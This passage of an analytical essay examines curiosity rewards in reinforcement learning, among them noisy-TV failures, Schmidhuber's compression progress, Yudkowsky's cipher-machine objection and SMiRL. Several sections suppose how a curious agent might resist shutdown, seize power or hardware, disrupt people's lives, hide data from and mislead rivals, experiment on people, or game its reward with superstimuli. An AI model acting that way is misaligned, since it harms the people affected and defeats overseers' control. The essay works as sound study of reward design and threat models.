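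Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, value information by how much it helps the agent with its task. A noisy TV is worth nothing because nothing on it helps the agent earn more task reward. They suggest basing the curiosity reward on changes in a running total of what the agent has found out. This total never falls and has an upper limit, which the agent can't exceed however long it watches TV. They prove that, with this kind of reward, the behaviour that earns the most reward overall is also the best behaviour for the task.

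### What a better reward leaves in place

All these methods change the reward, but changing the reward doesn't by itself change a value the agent has already learned. In the worked example with noise, a robot that trained only on discoveries valued pure noise at 0.8. If its designer then installs learning progress monitoring, the robot will still value noise at 0.8 until it tries some and receives less reward than it predicted. If the designer has stopped training the robot, the value won't fall at all.

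Designers do better to use one of these rewards from the beginning, because any noise the robot meets in training then gives it an example of something unpredictable that isn't rewarded. The agent with the critic still spent 29% of its last steps among the random screens, so it had many chances to learn this.

But the agent may have learned something other than avoiding noise. The noise in that grid was always on the right, just as the coin in CoinRun was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that had learned "stay left" would have done as well as one that had learned "avoid noise". In the mazes and the Atari games with random photographs, the noise always came from standing idle, so an agent could have avoided it by learning "keep moving". The researchers measured where the agents went and how much they learned or scored. To find out what the agents valued, someone would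 have to move the noise to the left half of the grid, or attach it to a different action, and watch what the agents did before further training corrected them.

The proof in *BAMDP Shaping* has a related limit, because it covers only behaviour that gets the most reward possible. An agent that misjudges which plans will bring reward may settle on other behaviour. Lidayan and colleagues still see a reason to want such proofs, because more powerful algorithms may get better at finding behaviour that earns the added reward while doing the task less well.

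### From watching noise to making it

A capable agent that ended up valuing unpredictability might go beyond watching a TV to switching it on, building more TVs, protecting them, and finally upsetting people's lives to see how they react. Each of these steps requires assumptions that the earlier ones don't.

An agent that values surprise in general only has to come across noise to watch it, but it also has to learn which of its actions produce noise before it can switch the noise on. The agents with the TV, the gadget and the faulty controller all learned this by trial and error.

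The experiments go no further, partly because the agents couldn't plan far enough ahead to build a television themselves. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To open the last two doors, a player has to leave two easier ones shut, even though opening them would bring points immediately. Burda and colleagues report that their agent rarely managed this, and then only by accident.

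A better planner could build a TV if it understood how TVs work and had the parts. It would also have to expect two TVs to be better than one, which doesn't follow from valuing surprise. In the worked example, surprise was either present or absent, so two screens would have no more value than one. A robot has a reason to keep adding screens only if its concept of surprise comes in degrees.

The agent can get only as much surprise as it can take in. If a robot's camera has 10,000 black-and-white pixels, it can get at most 10,000 bits of surprise per frame. One screen of static that fills the view already reaches that limit, so a second screen adds nothing. To get more, the robot would need more cameras and the computing power to process what they record. An agent that wants as much surprising input as possible may therefore put more effort into expanding its own hardware than into disturbing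 its surroundings.

### Guarding the screen

A robot that is content with one screen still has a reason to protect it. It would stop seeing static if someone cut the power, sold the TV or switched the robot off. How much this matters to the robot depends on how far ahead it looks, as measured by the discount γ.

Suppose the static is worth 1 per second, someone is going to switch the robot off in an hour, and the robot could prevent this by giving up one minute of static now. If γ is 0.99 per second, the minute is worth 45 and everything after the hour is worth practically nothing, so the robot goes on watching. If γ is 0.999999, the minute is worth 60 and everything after the hour is worth about 996,000, so the robot has a strong reason to prevent the shutdown. Burda and colleagues used a γ of 0.99 per step for the newness reward in their main comparisons between games, so an agent that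 valued the future as those agents did would give little weight to anything beyond the next few hundred steps.

A faint version of self-protection has already appeared in games. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that tells an agent its life in the game has ended, so dying only sent the agent back to the start. The agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. In Breakout, for example, the agent tried to stay alive because losing its last life replaced a complicated pattern of bricks with the familiar full wall. A real shutdown would be worse for such an agent, since it would bring no further surprise.

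A robot would resist people to protect its static only if it also understood that they could switch it off, believed it could stop them at an acceptable risk, and had no stronger value, such as doing what its owner asks. The risk may be enough to deter it. A screen and the electricity to run it cost little, so the owner might let the robot have them. Fighting over them would not be worth the risk while people could still win.

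However, an agent that is already safe can always become safer. If the chance of losing power is 1% a year, the robot can expect about a hundred years of static. If it cuts the chance to 0.1%, it can expect about a thousand. A person would soon stop installing generators because they had other things to do, but an agent that wanted only static would have no other use for its time. The agent's modest wants are therefore little comfort once it is powerful enough to take what it needs without much risk.

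### Why static is cheaper than chaos

An agent that values unpredictability could have reasons to seize a power station and still leave everyone's daily life alone. There is a strong argument that it wouldn't disrupt people and institutions for the sake of surprise, because it could get surprise from a random-number generator with far less effort.

A screen of 100 by 100 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random, gives 10,000 bits of surprise per frame. An election with sixteen equally likely winners gives 4 bits. At thirty frames a second, the screen gives as much surprise every second as 75,000 such elections. Throwing an election into confusion would take the agent months and might get it switched off. If the agent measures surprise in bits and understands both options, it should choose the screen.

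The argument depends on counting every pixel, and there are practical reasons not to. Burda and colleagues compared several ways of measuring surprise on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Raw pixels worked badly in every game, probably because small, irrelevant details caused most of the prediction error. Features, which are shorter descriptions of the picture, worked better. If a noisy screen is described only as "static", then every frame matches the prediction and the agent earns 0 bits for it, while it still earns 4 for the election.

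An agent may come to value unpredictability in the features of a scene even if its reward was calculated from pixels, because a concept such as "something unexpected happened" leaves out most of the detail in the camera image. Such an agent could find static worthless even though static would have earned it the maximum reward.

Counting in features rules out static, but the agent has other easy sources of unpredictability. A TV that picks one of sixteen shows at random gives 4 bits per press, the same as the election, and the agent can press the button again a second later. A capable agent could also run simulated elections all day. Suppose that a power cut would make each of 1,000 households respond in one of sixteen equally likely ways. Causing the power cut would give the agent 4,000 bits from a single act, but the TV gives as many in about 17 minutes.

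An agent that values surprising events in the world, rather than surprising inputs, has no use for the simulations or the TV. Similarly, a football fan who loves an upset isn't satisfied by a computer that prints random scores, because no match took place. But throwing a thousand sixteen-sided dice is also a real event, and one throw gives the same 4,000 bits as the power cut.

So even this agent needs another reason to prefer people to dice, and training could provide one. In a house, many of the unexpected events come from the people who live there, who rearrange the furniture or bring home a dog. If the robot has concepts of both people and surprise, training may reinforce both, or it may reinforce a single concept such as "someone did something I didn't expect", which no number of dice would satisfy. Whether this happens depends on what the robot's surprises had in common during training,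 so a robot trained in an empty house would have no particular reason to prefer people.

### When surprises wear out

People soon stop finding TV static surprising, even though they can't predict its pixels, and an agent's concept of surprise might work the same way. Each frame gives the agent 10,000 bits of surprise, which is exactly what it expected. If it values being more surprised than it expected to be, static has no value to it.

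An agent that values newness or unpredictability itself would find it hard to plan for either. If it expected a plan to surprise it more, it would already have raised its expectation, so by its own estimate the extra surprise from any plan averages zero. It could only look for situations where its estimates tend to be poor. It also has the most to learn in those situations, so it might behave much like an agent that values discovery.

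Le and colleagues give the agent a memory of its past surprises and reward it when a new one is unlike the others. White noise earns little reward because each frame surprises the agent in much the same way as the last. This method works well against noisy TVs, and it did best when the agent carried its TV. But an agent that came to value new kinds of surprise could be more troubling. It would lose interest in every machine it built, including the dice. A random-number generator would then be no substitute for a varied world, and the agent would have a reason to keep trying different disruptions. This version of the value is the one for which the argument that the agent could easily get what it values is weakest.

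Getting better at prediction could push the agent in the same direction. Firing the gadget at the walls was surprising only because the agent knew so little physics, and a better predictor would have to find something harder to predict. This makes little difference to an agent that just wants random inputs, because it can use a device that draws on thermal noise, which it can never learn to predict.

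Valuing unpredictability matters more if the agent wants surprises from people. Suppose it knows a town well enough to predict each resident's next choice between two options with 95% accuracy. Each choice then gives it an average of 0.29 bits of surprise. If it could disrupt their routines until each choice was as unpredictable as a coin toss, it would get 1 bit per choice. Its potential gain from disrupting people's lives grows as it gets better at predicting them.

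A very good predictor might also foresee how people would react to the disturbance. It could get around this by letting chance decide what the disturbance is, for instance by using random numbers to choose which trains run or whose bank payments go through. An agent that wants only random inputs could watch a random number generator and leave people alone, but this agent could easily use one to cause chaos, because a few random bits at the right point can change thousands of people's days. It would need control over the trains or the payments, which would give it another reason to seek power.

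The agent could be surprised more easily by knowing less. It could stop learning about the town, erase what it knows, or hide information from itself, for instance by encrypting it and deleting the key. Ignorance would make it worse at planning, so an agent that still had a power supply to defend would want to choose carefully what to forget. It might also refuse to count surprises it had arranged in this way, if its concept of surprise formed around events it had really tried to predict. If it did count them, forgetting the train timetable would be easier than disrupting the trains.

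## If the agent values discovery

An agent that values discovery wants to go from not knowing something to knowing it. A robot with this value gets what it wants at the moment it works out where the cellar pipes lead. Afterwards it still has the knowledge, but the cellar is worth nothing to it, because it valued finding out and has already done so.

A University of Oxford lecture handout similarly describes curiosity as a natural desire to gain knowledge, and it treats knowledge as factive, meaning that nobody can know something false. If the robot's concept of discovery is also factive, a wrong theory about the pipes doesn't count as a discovery, however neatly it seems to fit. A robot that valued only the moment when a theory seems to fit would be just as happy with the wrong one.

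The robot's behavior also depends on whose discoveries it values. If it wants to find things out itself, an encyclopedia would keep it busy for years. If it wants anyone at all to find things out, a child working out long division counts as much as its own insights, and it might do better to run a school. If it wants things to be found out for the first time, the encyclopedia would be useful only for checking what is already known. A robot that trains alone in a house has little chance to learn the difference between these goals, because it never sees anyone else learn.

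### Science, music and jokes

Schmidhuber argues that a desire for compression progress explains science, art and humour. Physicists, for example, look for laws that describe their observations in fewer bits. Newton's short law of gravity shortens the description of every falling apple. Einstein's general relativity saved more bits by explaining cases where Newton's predictions were slightly off. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large compression progress.

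In this theory, a thing is beautiful to someone who can describe it in few bits, and interesting only while that number is still falling. A song you have just heard ten times in a row is no longer interesting, and neither is one whose rhythm and tonality are so unfamiliar that it sounds like noise. The most interesting song is somewhere in between, with a pattern you are about to recognize. A joke combines familiar ideas so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts did separately. Schmidhuber also noticed "an idiotic grin" on his face in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling three balls.

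He thinks scientists and artists differ mainly in that scientists write down the regularity they have found. Someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without knowing which memories have become simpler.

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In its report on the conference, The New Atlantis (2009) objected that compression is only one part of creativity. There may be fractals behind Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm*, but people admire the painting itself, not the simple equations that would compress it. Schmidhuber could reply that viewers enjoy the process of compressing it, but he could say the same of any painting anyone likes.

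He suggests testing this by asking people how much they enjoy learning a hidden pattern and seeing whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest. The experiment with the cartoon monsters was fairly close to this test, but it measured choices instead of enjoyment, and the average effect of progress was small.

A designer can build an agent with this reward whether or not the theory is true of people.

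### Guessing where the next discovery is

A reward for progress comes after the work is done, so an agent that plans for discoveries has to guess beforehand which subjects will lead to progress. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Vincent Herrmann and Schmidhuber define a thing's interestingness as the compression progress an agent should expect from working on it further.

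When the robot adds something new to its compressed record of the past, the addition may be noise, or it may have a pattern of its own. The most interesting case is when the addition and the old record help explain each other, as the pipes in the cellar help explain the pipes in the kitchen.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the shortest description of the whole record that can be found with a given amount of effort. As effort increases, this length stays level for a while, drops at a breakthrough, and levels off again. They ask whether the curve so far can predict another drop. Their main result is that the chance of one is roughly

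P(another drop) ≈ 2^−(t − m)

Here m is the complexity, in bits, of the model that brought the last breakthrough, and t is the highest complexity the agent has searched since. The difference, t − m, is called the stagnation length. If the last breakthrough came with a model of 100 bits and the agent has found nothing better up to 110 bits, the formula gives odds of about 1 in 1,000. At 120 bits, the odds are about 1 in a million. These figures leave out a factor that depends on the length of the data, so the steep decline is more reliable than the exact odds.

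How much progress to expect also depends on where the data came from. A monkey may have typed the data at random, or it may have typed a program at random and the data are the program's output. Suppose the best description so far is 100 bits longer than t. Another breakthrough should then save about 2 bits in the first case and about 50 in the second. It is also about 99 times as likely in the second case, so the expected progress is about 2,475 times as great. The agent therefore has much more reason to keep looking if it thinks something like a short program produced its world.

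Under a third assumption, which also penalizes programs that take a long time to run, the agent has almost no chance of further progress, because it would probably have already found any quick way to compress the data.

In this theory, how recently the last breakthrough happened matters far more than the size or number of past breakthroughs. Many existing methods instead use the size of the latest progress.

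The proofs measure effort on a scale that grows faster than any computer could follow, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on three simple kinds of computer. In one test they ran about 2.3 billion short programs for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress again meant that more was likely, and the expected progress shrank as the stall got longer. But they suspect that subjects such as biology and the weather are different, because each discovery uncovers new puzzles. In those subjects, a long record of progress may be a better guide to future progress than the latest stall. An agent that judged only by the latest stall might have stopped studying gravity during the two centuries between Newton and Einstein.

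### The cipher machine

At the same conference, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal to give an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in the question session. He describes the exchange in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk published by MIRI. He agreed that science compresses data, but argued that an AI could make much more compression progress by building a machine that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key and then reveals the key.

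Suppose the machine takes a billion 1s, encrypts them with a random 256-bit key, and shows the result on a screen. To anyone without the key, it looks like static. Wagner (2001), in *Perfect compression and true randomness*, uses a similar file to show that perfect compression is unrealistic, since it would seem to require breaking every existing cipher. Without the key, the robot has to store all billion bits. Its camera has 10,000 black-and-white pixels and takes thirty frames a second, so recording them all takes about 56 minutes.

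Then the machine reveals the key. The robot can now describe everything it saw as "a billion 1s, encrypted with this key". If the program for doing this takes 10,000 bits, the saving is

1,000,000,000 − (10,000 + 256) = 999,989,744 bits

The robot earned 940 for working out when the boiler fires.

An agent can't save more bits than it has taken in, and the machine gives the robot about 99.999% of that maximum. Science brings much less reward, because most of what the robot sees is already partly predictable. An hour of apples falling past a white wall takes few bits to describe even without Newton's law, and the law can save only some of those. The law also brings the reward only once, because afterwards the robot can describe every new apple in few bits from the start.

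The result is the same over a whole lifetime. Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could store about 100,000 bits a second for a lifetime, or 300 trillion bits. Even if a single theory could compress all of those bits to nothing, an agent would earn more reward from reading a gigabyte of encrypted 1s every second for eleven hours.

### Does the builder already know the answer?

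The robot that built the machine knows that the hidden stream is all 1s. If it also chose the key and remembered it, it could describe the stream in 10,256 bits from the beginning and would make no progress. To make progress, it must not know the key at first, which it can easily arrange by having the machine pick the key at random and keep it hidden until the end.

In another sense, the robot might already have the short description. Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), discusses a version of the trick suggested by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a very long sequence that looks random, and the agent then gets to see the seed. Looks points out that the gain depends on how the agent accounts for a program's running time. If running time doesn't count, seeing the seed doesn't shorten the agent's description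 of the sequence, because the agent can already describe it as "try every seed until one produces the opening bits, then keep going."

If the measure of a program's complexity includes the logarithm of its running time, the seed saves at most about the logarithm of its length in bits, which is about 8 bits for a 256-bit seed. Only an agent that can't try every seed gets the huge reward. That includes any agent anyone could build, because a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

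| What earns the reward | Bits earned from one run of the machine |
|---|---|
| Surprise | About a billion, all before the robot can make sense of anything |
| Information gain about the key | At most 256 |
| Compression progress, if running time is free | 0 |
| Compression progress, if running time counts as its logarithm | At most about 8 |
| Compression progress, for an agent that can't search for the key | 999,989,744 |

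Information gain handles this case well. A robot that understands the machine is unsure only about the key, so it can learn at most 256 bits from the stream, however long it is.

The trick might also stop working after the first time. The reward compares the old compressor with the new one on the same history, which by then includes the key. If the compressor has already learned to check whether a stream ends with its own key, it can handle the next stream without improving, so there is no progress to reward. A compressor that predicts each bit only from earlier ones couldn't do this, because the key comes last, so the trick would work every time. With the first kind of compressor, the robot would have to keep inventing new ways to hide the key, which is a little like research.

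A robot that judged subjects only by how long they had stalled would leave before the hour was up, but the robot that built the machine knows the key is coming. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that an agent can predict better when it recognises what kind of thing it is dealing with.

Looks suggests giving no weight to progress on such sequences and more weight to progress on things like books and pictures of faces. The agent would then get no reward from the cipher machine, but the designer would have to decide in advance which data are worth understanding. A general curiosity reward was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that decision.

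### Would a trained agent want the machine?

Yudkowsky was objecting to a goal that programmers write into an AI directly. His objection is hard to answer if an agent actually chooses whatever brings the most compression progress and can't search for the key.

An agent trained on this reward would not necessarily want the machine. The house robot earned its rewards from pipes, a boiler and a puzzle box. If those rewards reinforced a desire to find out how things in a house work, the cipher machine may not appeal to it. The robot might understand that the machine would bring it the largest reward of its life, just as Byrnes understands what cocaine would do, and still not want it. To want the machine before trying it, the robot would have to value progress itself, through a concept like "my past now takes fewer bits to describe".

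An unusually large reward could change what the robot values. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a blog post about Elon Musk's proposal for a "maximally curious" AI, suggests that most formal definitions of curiosity probably have a superstimulus, something that scores extremely well but that people would find very boring. The robot might come across one by accident. Suppose it records an encrypted backup of its owner's files and learns the password a week later. If the files are repetitive, the robot could earn a reward in the hundreds of millions instead of its usual hundreds. Even with a small step size, the resulting update would attach enormous value to passwords, locked files or whatever else the robot was thinking about. A cap on the reward, like the one Dai and colleagues put on their bonus for language models, would make this less likely.

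The objection is therefore strong evidence that compression progress is a bad thing to maximise, but much weaker evidence about what a robot would want after training in a house without a cipher machine.

### The digits of π and Rule 110

Byrnes gives the digits of π and a pattern called Rule 110 as examples of subjects that could absorb a curious AI. Each appeals to a different kind of discoverer.

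A robot that has a program for π can't compress the digits any further, but it doesn't know the trillionth digit until it computes it. If the robot counts any answer it works out as a discovery, it can keep making discoveries by computing more digits forever. If it wants to be the first to know, it has to start beyond the last digit anyone has computed. A robot that cares about progress will lose interest once it has the program. A progress reward gives nothing for further digits, so training could also teach the robot to leave them alone, provided it tried computing some during training.

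If any answer counts as a discovery, the robot doesn't need π, because it could toss a coin and look at the result. To prefer π to the coin, it must want to work answers out, not just be shown them.

Rule 110 starts with a row of black and white cells and produces the next row from it. A cell turns white if it and its right-hand neighbour are both white, or if it and both its neighbours are black. Otherwise it turns black. This rule produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and with enough space it can carry out any computation. Rule 110 has structures to find as well as facts to look up, so it could also appeal to a robot that wants regularities.

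In another test, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran Rule 110 on a loop of 512 cells from about 34 million different starting rows. Here too, long stalls usually meant that little was left to find. A robot that wanted progress could follow one row until it stalled and then start another. A loop of that size has 2⁵¹² possible starting rows, so the robot would not run out.

### Setting itself puzzles

The robot could make its own puzzles, but whoever makes a puzzle usually knows the answer. It could avoid this by leaving the details to chance, for example by scrambling a Rubik's cube with its camera off.

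Another approach is to give the agent an opponent. In 1997 Schmidhuber described a system with two modules that proposed small computing experiments and bet on the results. A module won a bet when it predicted the result correctly and the other didn't. This rewarded each module for finding regularities that the other hadn't learned.

An artificial agent might be better than people at making its puzzles last. Looks notes that people discount a reward t steps away by roughly 1/(1 + t), which makes immediate rewards so tempting that we turn to the solutions page too soon and spoil our own fun. Looks suggests that this is why people like works of art that control how fast we can understand them. An agent that discounts by a constant factor γ per step doesn't change its mind as a reward gets closer, so it could keep sealed answers within reach and open each one when it had planned to.

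Puzzles like these suit a robot that wants to find things out itself. They also suit one that wants things found out for the first time, as long as it doesn't care whether they matter. General methods will solve any scramble of a Rubik's cube, but there are so many scrambles that almost every one the robot solved would be solved for the first time.

### Forgetting in order to find out again

A robot that had run out of things to discover could erase something it knew and work it out again. People sometimes wish they could forget a favourite novel and read it again, and a robot might be able to do that.

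Whether the robot would gain reward by erasing something and relearning it depends on what it erases. If it deletes the boiler's rule but keeps the log of when the boiler fired, its description of the past gets 940 bits longer. If the reward can go negative, the robot loses 940 at that point and only gets the 940 back by relearning the rule. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step and ten steps in between, the 940 it gets back is worth about 850 when it makes the decision, so the plan loses about 90. If the designer counts only improvements, the robot gains 940 every round.

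If the robot deletes the log as well, it loses no reward, even if the reward can go negative, because it has no past records left to describe badly. It can then watch the boiler for another 1,000 minutes, notice the rule, and earn 940 again. Schmidhuber's design would prevent this, because its first principle is to "store everything". His reason is that the data are the only basis for knowing anything about the world, but the principle also stops the agent from earning a reward twice for the same discovery.

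The robot might want to forget what it has learned even if the reward rules that out. If it values finding things out itself, a second discovery of the boiler's rule may be as good as the first. If it wants things to be found out for the first time, forgetting is useless, because the first time has already happened. If it wants anyone to find things out, it would do better to start up copies of itself with empty memories and let each of them discover the rule. It could then keep all the knowledge it needed, but it would always have a use for more computers to run the copies.

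### Keeping answers from other people

Suppose the robot has worked out why the cellar floods, and its owner asks. A robot that only wants to find things out itself has no reason to keep quiet, since telling the owner doesn't undo its own discovery. But it might mind being told things, because once someone gives it an answer, it can no longer discover that answer itself. It may therefore avoid experts or ask them not to speak.

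If the robot wants anyone to find things out, and being told doesn't count as finding out, it may give hints and hold back the answer, as a teacher might. This could be good for a pupil. But the robot might also leave a doctor to work out an answer she needed today, which would be bad for her patient.

A robot that wants new discoveries to be made would normally share what it knows, because its results would help others make them. But if it wants to be first itself, other researchers are its rivals, and it has a reason to hide data from them, mislead them or take the equipment they need. Human scientists sometimes want to be first too, but they usually want other things as well, and they work with people who can catch them doing this.

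### Experiments on people

An agent that values discovery can study people as it would any other subject, and Schmidhuber expects AIs to find them interesting, but being experimented on can be unpleasant. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical curious AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group, or keeps people in tanks and pokes at them to see what happens.

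An agent that values discovery would treat people differently from one that wants to be surprised by them. To find out what caused a result, an experimenter changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Throwing a whole town into chaos would spoil the experiment, so the agent might prefer to keep the town orderly and closely watched, and change only the water supply on one street.

The agent would also want to stop studying a subject once it had learned enough. Astral Codex Ten points out that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very happy rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to experiments that were less pleasant for the rats. The agent might similarly study human happiness for a while. It might also decide that living people were an inefficient source of data, dissect a few thousand of them, and do the rest of its research in simulations.

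An agent that valued compression progress as such would probably not experiment on people, because it could make more progress by studying a cipher machine, which wouldn't resist. It would want to experiment on people only if it cared what its discoveries were about. It could have learned to care about this in a house where many of its discoveries were about the people who lived there. If it wanted things to be found out for the first time, it would have no reason to repeat an experiment once it trusted the result. But if it wanted to find things out itself and was willing to forget them, it could run the same experiment again and again.

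## If the agent values understanding

Suppose the house robot wants to understand its house. Once it knows where the cellar pipes lead, it has what it wants for as long as it remembers the answer and nobody moves the pipes. Unlike a robot that values discovery, it would not want to forget the answer and work it out again, and it would be happy to read it in a manual.

Understanding something here means having a model that correctly accounts for how it behaves, including in conditions that haven't come up. The robot understands the boiler if it knows why the boiler fires every fourth minute and what would happen if someone closed a valve.

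### Whether a curiosity reward would teach this

Rewards for learning progress stop once the agent understands something, so they are an odd way to teach it to value understanding. The robot spends most of its day among things it already understands, and it gets no reward for them. If a concept such as "this makes sense to me" is active throughout, the Rescorla–Wagner rule will push its value toward zero. The concept of "coming to understand" keeps its value because it is active only when there is a reward.

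But in Byrnes's picture, a concept gains or loses value only while it is active in the agent's thoughts, and people seldom think about how well they understand a door handle. If the robot thinks about understanding mainly when it plans to understand something and when it succeeds, as it may, the concept could keep its value. So a progress reward probably favours discovery, but an agent trained on it could still come to value understanding.

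A designer could aim more directly at understanding by rewarding the robot at every step for predicting correctly. But the easiest things to predict are those that never change, such as the blank wall in the hallway.

### Knowledge, belief and understanding

Philosophers disagree about what curiosity aims at. In *Natural curiosity* (2023), Jennifer Nagel of the University of Toronto argues that it aims at knowledge, which has to be true. She compares surprise with the signals behind thirst. Neurons in the forebrain respond to changes in ion concentration, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated. Surprise is similarly a sign that an animal is probably learning something, but the function of curiosity is to gain knowledge. The signal can be misleading, since an illusion can surprise the animal and leave it with a false belief.

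Peter Carruthers holds that animals can be curious without any model of their own minds. A cat that meets a mechanical toy wavers between treating it as a mouse, a ball or a piece of paper on a string, and investigates until the wavering stops. In some passages, Carruthers writes that curiosity is satisfied by acquiring a belief that answers the question. Nagel objects that a false belief could also stop the wavering, and that making animals more decisive wouldn't help them unless it also tended to make them right. She grants that Carruthers could reply that looking at things and touching them usually makes beliefs more accurate.

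A belief can also be true by luck. Suppose the cellar's water gauge is stuck on "dry", and the cellar happens to be dry. A robot that wants true beliefs has one here, but a robot that wants knowledge still lacks it, because the gauge would have read "dry" in a flood too. Nagel gives a similar example of a chess program that starts with random opinions about which moves are good and happens to beat a weak opponent. After millions of varied games, training has removed the opinions that worked by accident, and the rest remain because they are right.

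A robot that wants understanding also wants to know why the cellar floods when it does. A robot that instead valued each true belief equally could spend its time measuring the distance between every pair of books in the house, and a thousand books would give it 499,500 facts. The robot that valued understanding would get little from this, because the distances don't explain anything.

Some evidence suggests that people want knowledge that lasts. Nagel describes an experiment by Hsee and Ruan, who left people for four minutes in a room with trick pens. Ten pens with red stickers always gave a mild electric shock, ten with green stickers never did, and ten with yellow stickers might or might not. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. Yet people don't spend their free time flipping coins, which are just as uncertain. Nagel suggests that this is because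 people learn something lasting from clicking a pen, whether it gives shocks, but learn nothing from a coin toss about the next one. A shock may also simply be more exciting than a coin toss. Counting how often people went back to yellow pens they had already tried would help distinguish these explanations.

Nagel concludes, though, that curiosity is a desire to *gain* knowledge, which is closer to valuing discovery. Rhesus monkeys will work at a puzzle of six catches and levers until they can open it reliably, even though they can see there is no food inside. This suggests that they like solving the puzzle, but it doesn't suggest that they care about remembering how to do it the next day.

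### Learning more or leaving less to understand

A robot that wants to understand its world can learn more about it or reduce how much there is to understand. Suppose the house contains 100 things and the robot understands 60 of them. The table compares its options, counting only the things still around it after each one.

| What the robot does | Things understood | Share understood | Things not understood |
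|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| Studies ten more things | 70 | 70% | 30 |
| Throws out the other forty | 60 | 100% | 0 |
| Shuts itself in a cupboard with five familiar things | 5 | 100% | 0 |

If the robot values the number of things it understands, it should study. If it values the share of things around it that it understands, or dislikes having things around that it doesn't understand, throwing those things out works at least as well and may be much faster. Studying the forty things it doesn't understand would take 400 hours at ten hours each, while throwing them out would take less than seven hours at ten minutes each.

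These policies look alike early in training, when the robot can't throw anything out and can only make a thing less confusing by studying it. They lead to different behavior once the robot can lift boxes and lock doors, because it can then remove confusing things or shut them out instead of studying them.

Learning more takes equipment. The robot can work out the plumbing with a camera and enough time, but to understand why the pipes corrode it needs a microscope and a chemistry laboratory. Equipment tends to get more expensive as the easy questions run out. To see details half the size, for example, a telescope needs a mirror twice as wide, with four times the area. The robot would also want computers to test its models, storage for what it has learned, and the money and electricity to run all this.

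Whether the robot could ever finish depends on what it wants to understand. There might be a limited number of general principles, and a robot that wanted to understand only those could eventually learn them all. But if it wanted to understand why each grain of sand lies where it does, it would always have a use for another sensor.

An agent that values understanding must also keep updating what it knows, because the world changes. If the owner brings home a new appliance every month, a robot that understood everything in the house in January no longer will by February. It could study each appliance as it arrives, or it could stop the deliveries. A robot that was eager to learn at first might therefore try to prevent change once it understood everything, because any change would then threaten the understanding it valued. People cause many of these changes. The robot could understand people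 better by studying them closely or by giving them fixed routines.

### Agents that make their surroundings predictable

Researchers have built agents that are rewarded for keeping things familiar. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, a name short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, use the reward

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is how probable the current situation is, judging by what the agent has met so far in the same episode. Their version of the game Tetris has a board of 40 squares. If each square has been empty 90% of the time, an empty board earns about −6 bits, and each filled square costs about 3 bits more. New blocks keep falling, so the agent has to keep clearing rows to hold the board in its usual state.

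After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimising agent played almost perfectly and never lost, although the researchers never rewarded it for clearing rows or staying alive. Agents rewarded for newness or surprise built ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while the researchers threw boxes at it, whereas humanoids rewarded for newness or surprise jumped off.

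These agents sometimes found unwanted ways to keep things familiar. In Doom, they tried to end the game as soon as possible because this took them back to a starting scene they knew, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the character invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could lose quickly by stacking its pieces in a single tower, so the researchers made the game restart within the same episode. Burda and colleagues had seen the reverse in their curious agents, which avoided dying because the start of the game was too familiar.

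In Carnival, an Atari shooting-gallery game, the agent reduced the number of moving objects on the screen. This is close to what the robot does when it throws out things it doesn't understand, although shooting the targets is also the normal way to play. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that adding a small amount of the same reward to an agent's usual reward for managing energy made energy use steadier in a simulation.

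SMiRL rewards an agent for being in familiar situations, not for finding new ones or improving its model, so its reward is not a curiosity reward in the usual sense. It doesn't measure understanding either. The robot understands the cellar meter completely, but it would get little reward for watching it, because the meter always shows a number it has never shown before. The experiments therefore show how an agent behaves when its reward favours stability, but not whether a curious agent would come to value stability.

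Berseth and colleagues do show that an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise need not be passive. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed every time. The trained agent looked for the doors, accepting more surprise early on to have less later. It learned to do this only when the researchers added a reward for visiting new places, because otherwise it didn't explore enough to find the room. In environments where nothing disturbs the agent, they expect it to find some trivial way to keep things the same. A robot with this reward might sit still in an empty house and start interfering when a family moved in.

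### Ideal knowledge-seekers

Other researchers have studied what a perfect reasoner would do if it wanted only knowledge. They build on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and plans to collect the most reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely.

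This kind of agent keeps a list of candidate worlds, each with a weight w that says how likely the agent thinks it is. The agent's probability for the next observation e is the weighted average of what the candidates predict:

ξ(e) = sum over all worlds ν of w(ν) × ν(e)

where ν(e) is the probability that world ν gives to e. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use this formula to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. The first comes from weight spread over several candidates, and the second from worlds in which ν(e) is neither 0 nor 1.

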